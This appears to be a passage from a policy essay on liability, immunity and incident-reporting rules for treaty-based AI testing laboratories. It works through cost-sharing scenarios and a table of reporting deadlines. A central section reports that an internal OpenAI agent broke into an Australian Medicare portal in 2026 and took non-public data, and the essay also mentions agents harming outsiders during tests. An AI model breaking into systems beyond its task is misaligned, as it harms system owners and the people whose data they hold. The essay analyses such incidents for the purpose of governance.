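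A laboratory founded by treaty would raise the question in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* of how far international organisations are immune from lawsuits in US courts. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal power plant in Gujarat. Local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over damage to air, land and water. A US law from 1945 gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. The corporation argued that this meant the almost complete immunity governments had in 1945. In 2019 the US Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one, holding that international organisations have only the narrower immunity governments have today.

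The villagers still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was mainly about conduct in India, and the exception for commercial activity requires a close enough link to the United States. Patients in F could have the same difficulty if they sued a treaty laboratory in the US over a test run in A. The Supreme Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can give it more immunity than the 1945 law does.

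European courts have considered whether the claimant has another remedy. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the European Space Agency's immunity from claims by two workers, partly because they could have used the agency's own appeals board. The patients would have no such board unless the founders created one. The treaty should therefore waive immunity for injuries to outsiders, or send their claims to an independent tribunal whose awards the laboratory must pay.

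State responsibility is a matter between governments. F would have to show that the conduct was legally attributable to A and that it breached a duty under international law. Conduct by a ministry or state institute counts as the state's own, so the UK AI Security Institute's tests would be easy to attribute to the UK. A private company's conduct normally does not, unless the state directed or controlled it. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

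A can also break its own duty of care if it knows that people are using its territory to harm another country and does nothing reasonable to stop them. It is disputed when breaking into a foreign computer without causing physical damage itself violates international law. The patients can't rely on F to pursue a claim against A, since F may put good relations with A first.

### A loss of €10 million

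Suppose a court orders the firm from B to pay €10 million to the patients and the clinic. The firm's insurance covers €3 million. The operator contributed to the accident by leaving a connection open, but its contract with the firm caps its liability at €2 million. The developer in C accepts no liability in its terms of use. The firm must therefore pay the remaining €5 million itself. If it has only €1 million, the patients and the clinic will be €4 million short of what the court awarded them.

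The victims could instead sue the operator, which can't use its cap against them. This helps only if the operator has money, and a non-profit laboratory with few assets beyond a machine it doesn't own might also go bankrupt. Courts in many countries disregard a cap if the party relying on it caused the harm deliberately, and some also do so for gross negligence, but this doesn't help if the operator can't pay.

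A and B could guarantee the missing €5 million. If they shared it 60/40, like the running costs, A would pay €3 million and B €2 million. Victims could be paid quickly, and no insurer would have to estimate the risk in advance. But taxpayers would carry the risk of a commercial product, and the firm would have less reason to be careful. In the EU, a free guarantee for selected companies could also count as state aid.

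Compulsory insurance would make users pay for the risk they create. If a test had one chance in 1,000 of causing such a loss, insuring the missing €5 million would cost €5,000 on average, before the insurer's costs and profit. At one chance in 100, it would cost €50,000, five times the €10,000 cost of the hospital test's 5,000 GPU-hours at €2 an hour. Insurers have little basis for choosing between these probabilities. In the 2026 incidents, the share of runs in which agents acted against outsiders was about 1,900 times as high in the UK institute's tests as in Anthropic's. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, so a duty to insure might keep small firms out.

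Joint liability lets victims claim the whole sum from any responsible party, which then recovers what it can from the others. Suppose a court awards €10 million and finds the operator 50% at fault, the user 30% and the developer 20%. If the operator can pay only €2 million and the user has only €3 million of insurance, the developer pays the remaining €5 million, although its own share is €2 million. This is good for the victims, but the developer could avoid the risk by refusing to let the laboratory test its model.

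We would combine insurance with a guarantee from the two governments. The operator would buy one policy for all tests, covering perhaps the first €5 million, and charge users according to the risk of their projects. The governments would cover a fixed amount above that and could reclaim the money from anyone who ignored an alarm or concealed a known danger. Victims would claim from the laboratory, without first having to find out which company had made the mistake.

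Much of Europe has a similar system for nuclear power. The plant's operator is liable without proof of fault and must have insurance, and governments add public money for large accidents. Governments have accepted this arrangement even when victims might live in another country. The comparison has limits, because nuclear insurers have decades of experience and a reactor has a known location.

### Who must report an incident

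Reporting duties depend on what happened, which organisation was responsible for the system or data, and where that organisation is located. A single incident can trigger several reporting deadlines.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Provider of a high-risk system on the market or in a real-world test, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
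| GDPR and its UK version | Controller, to the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness |
| EU cyber security directive (NIS2) | Hospitals, data centres and other covered bodies, to the national cyber authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for the final report |
| Japanese privacy law | Business that handles the data, to the Personal Information Protection Commission | About 3–5 days, then usually 30 days for a full report |
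| Singaporean privacy law | Organisation that controls the data, to the Personal Data Protection Commission | 3 days after it finds that the breach must be reported |
| California's law on frontier AI (SB 53) | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's emergency office | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The omnibus changed who receives incident reports for some AI systems. If the AI Office supervises a system, for instance because one company made both the model and the product, the provider reports to the AI Office, which informs the national authority. The hospital firm would normally report in the country where the incident happened.

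The duties in the table leave a large gap in the area where joint laboratories would work. The AI Act's duty covers finished high-risk products and real-world tests, and it will probably have limited practical effect until December 2027 because the start of the high-risk rules was postponed. The privacy laws apply only to personal data. California's law covers only a few very serious kinds of incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A prototype could escape from a closed test and read another organisation's internal files without touching personal data or hurting anyone, roughly as happened in Australia. Such an incident may fall under none of these duties.

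### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for a test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data and wrote a small test file to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence given in documents that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament in November.

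| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's first known internal record of it | 19 June – 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August – 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 – 19 September | 9 days |

*Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware) counts one more day for the first two stages, because it was still 18 June in the US when the breach happened.

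OpenAI said it spent the second delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Some checking was necessary, since the company had found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs. But it could have told Services Australia that it was still checking. The owner of a system can often confirm a break-in from its own logs faster than an outsider can.

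The email went to a public address for tips about security flaws, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Albanese and the AI safety institute did not hear about it until the ninth day, so the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay too.

OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to report sooner. It and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary hearing that such reports are currently at a company's discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty, according to Okaz's *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*. It is less clear whether the break-in itself was lawful. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from a news aggregator, says the agent broke no current law. It also says the police had not investigated because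 nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that no crime took place.

A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI became aware of the incident on 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have brought the news forward by 26 days and a 15-day rule by 14. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that, because a duty to report starts only when someone notices the incident.

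In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case. It plans a new regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. The review itself created no reporting duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

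### When a contract forbids the warning

Confidentiality clauses are most harmful where no law requires a report. A contract normally allows disclosures that the law requires, but this exception does not cover voluntary warnings. If the operator phones the clinic in F to warn it, the firm from B could complain that the call revealed its unreleased product, and the developer could complain that it revealed a weakness in its model. Even a legally required report may breach the contract if the contract allows only disclosures required by B's law and the duty to report comes from A's.

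The parties may also stay silent because they fear liability. A prompt warning can look like an admission of fault, and many insurance policies forbid the company to admit liability without the insurer's consent. A good clause would state that a warning is not an admission of fault, and the laboratory's insurer should agree to the clause in advance. Australia may go further. HeadTopics reports that companies there can expect some protection from penalties if they report on time.

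Some secrecy is reasonable while a security hole is still open. OpenAI's reporting framework, published six days after the email to Services Australia, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication does not justify delay in telling the system's owner, who can close the hole and look for other damage.

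The laboratory's contracts should therefore let the operator warn affected people and the authorities of both countries without asking the user or developer for permission. The first warning needs to include only the time of the incident, the systems concerned, what the agent did and how to reach the person on duty. It can leave out source code, test tasks and the firm's name if the recipient doesn't need them. The operator can send export-controlled details later, once a licence or an exception allows it.

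We would require this warning within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion, even if the facts are uncertain, and a fuller report after 72 hours. Any shorter legal deadlines would also apply. The operator should phone as well as write, and keep trying until a named person confirms receipt. In the hospital case, an operator would not have met this duty by emailing the clinic's general address at 2 a.m. if the receptionist first read the message the next afternoon.
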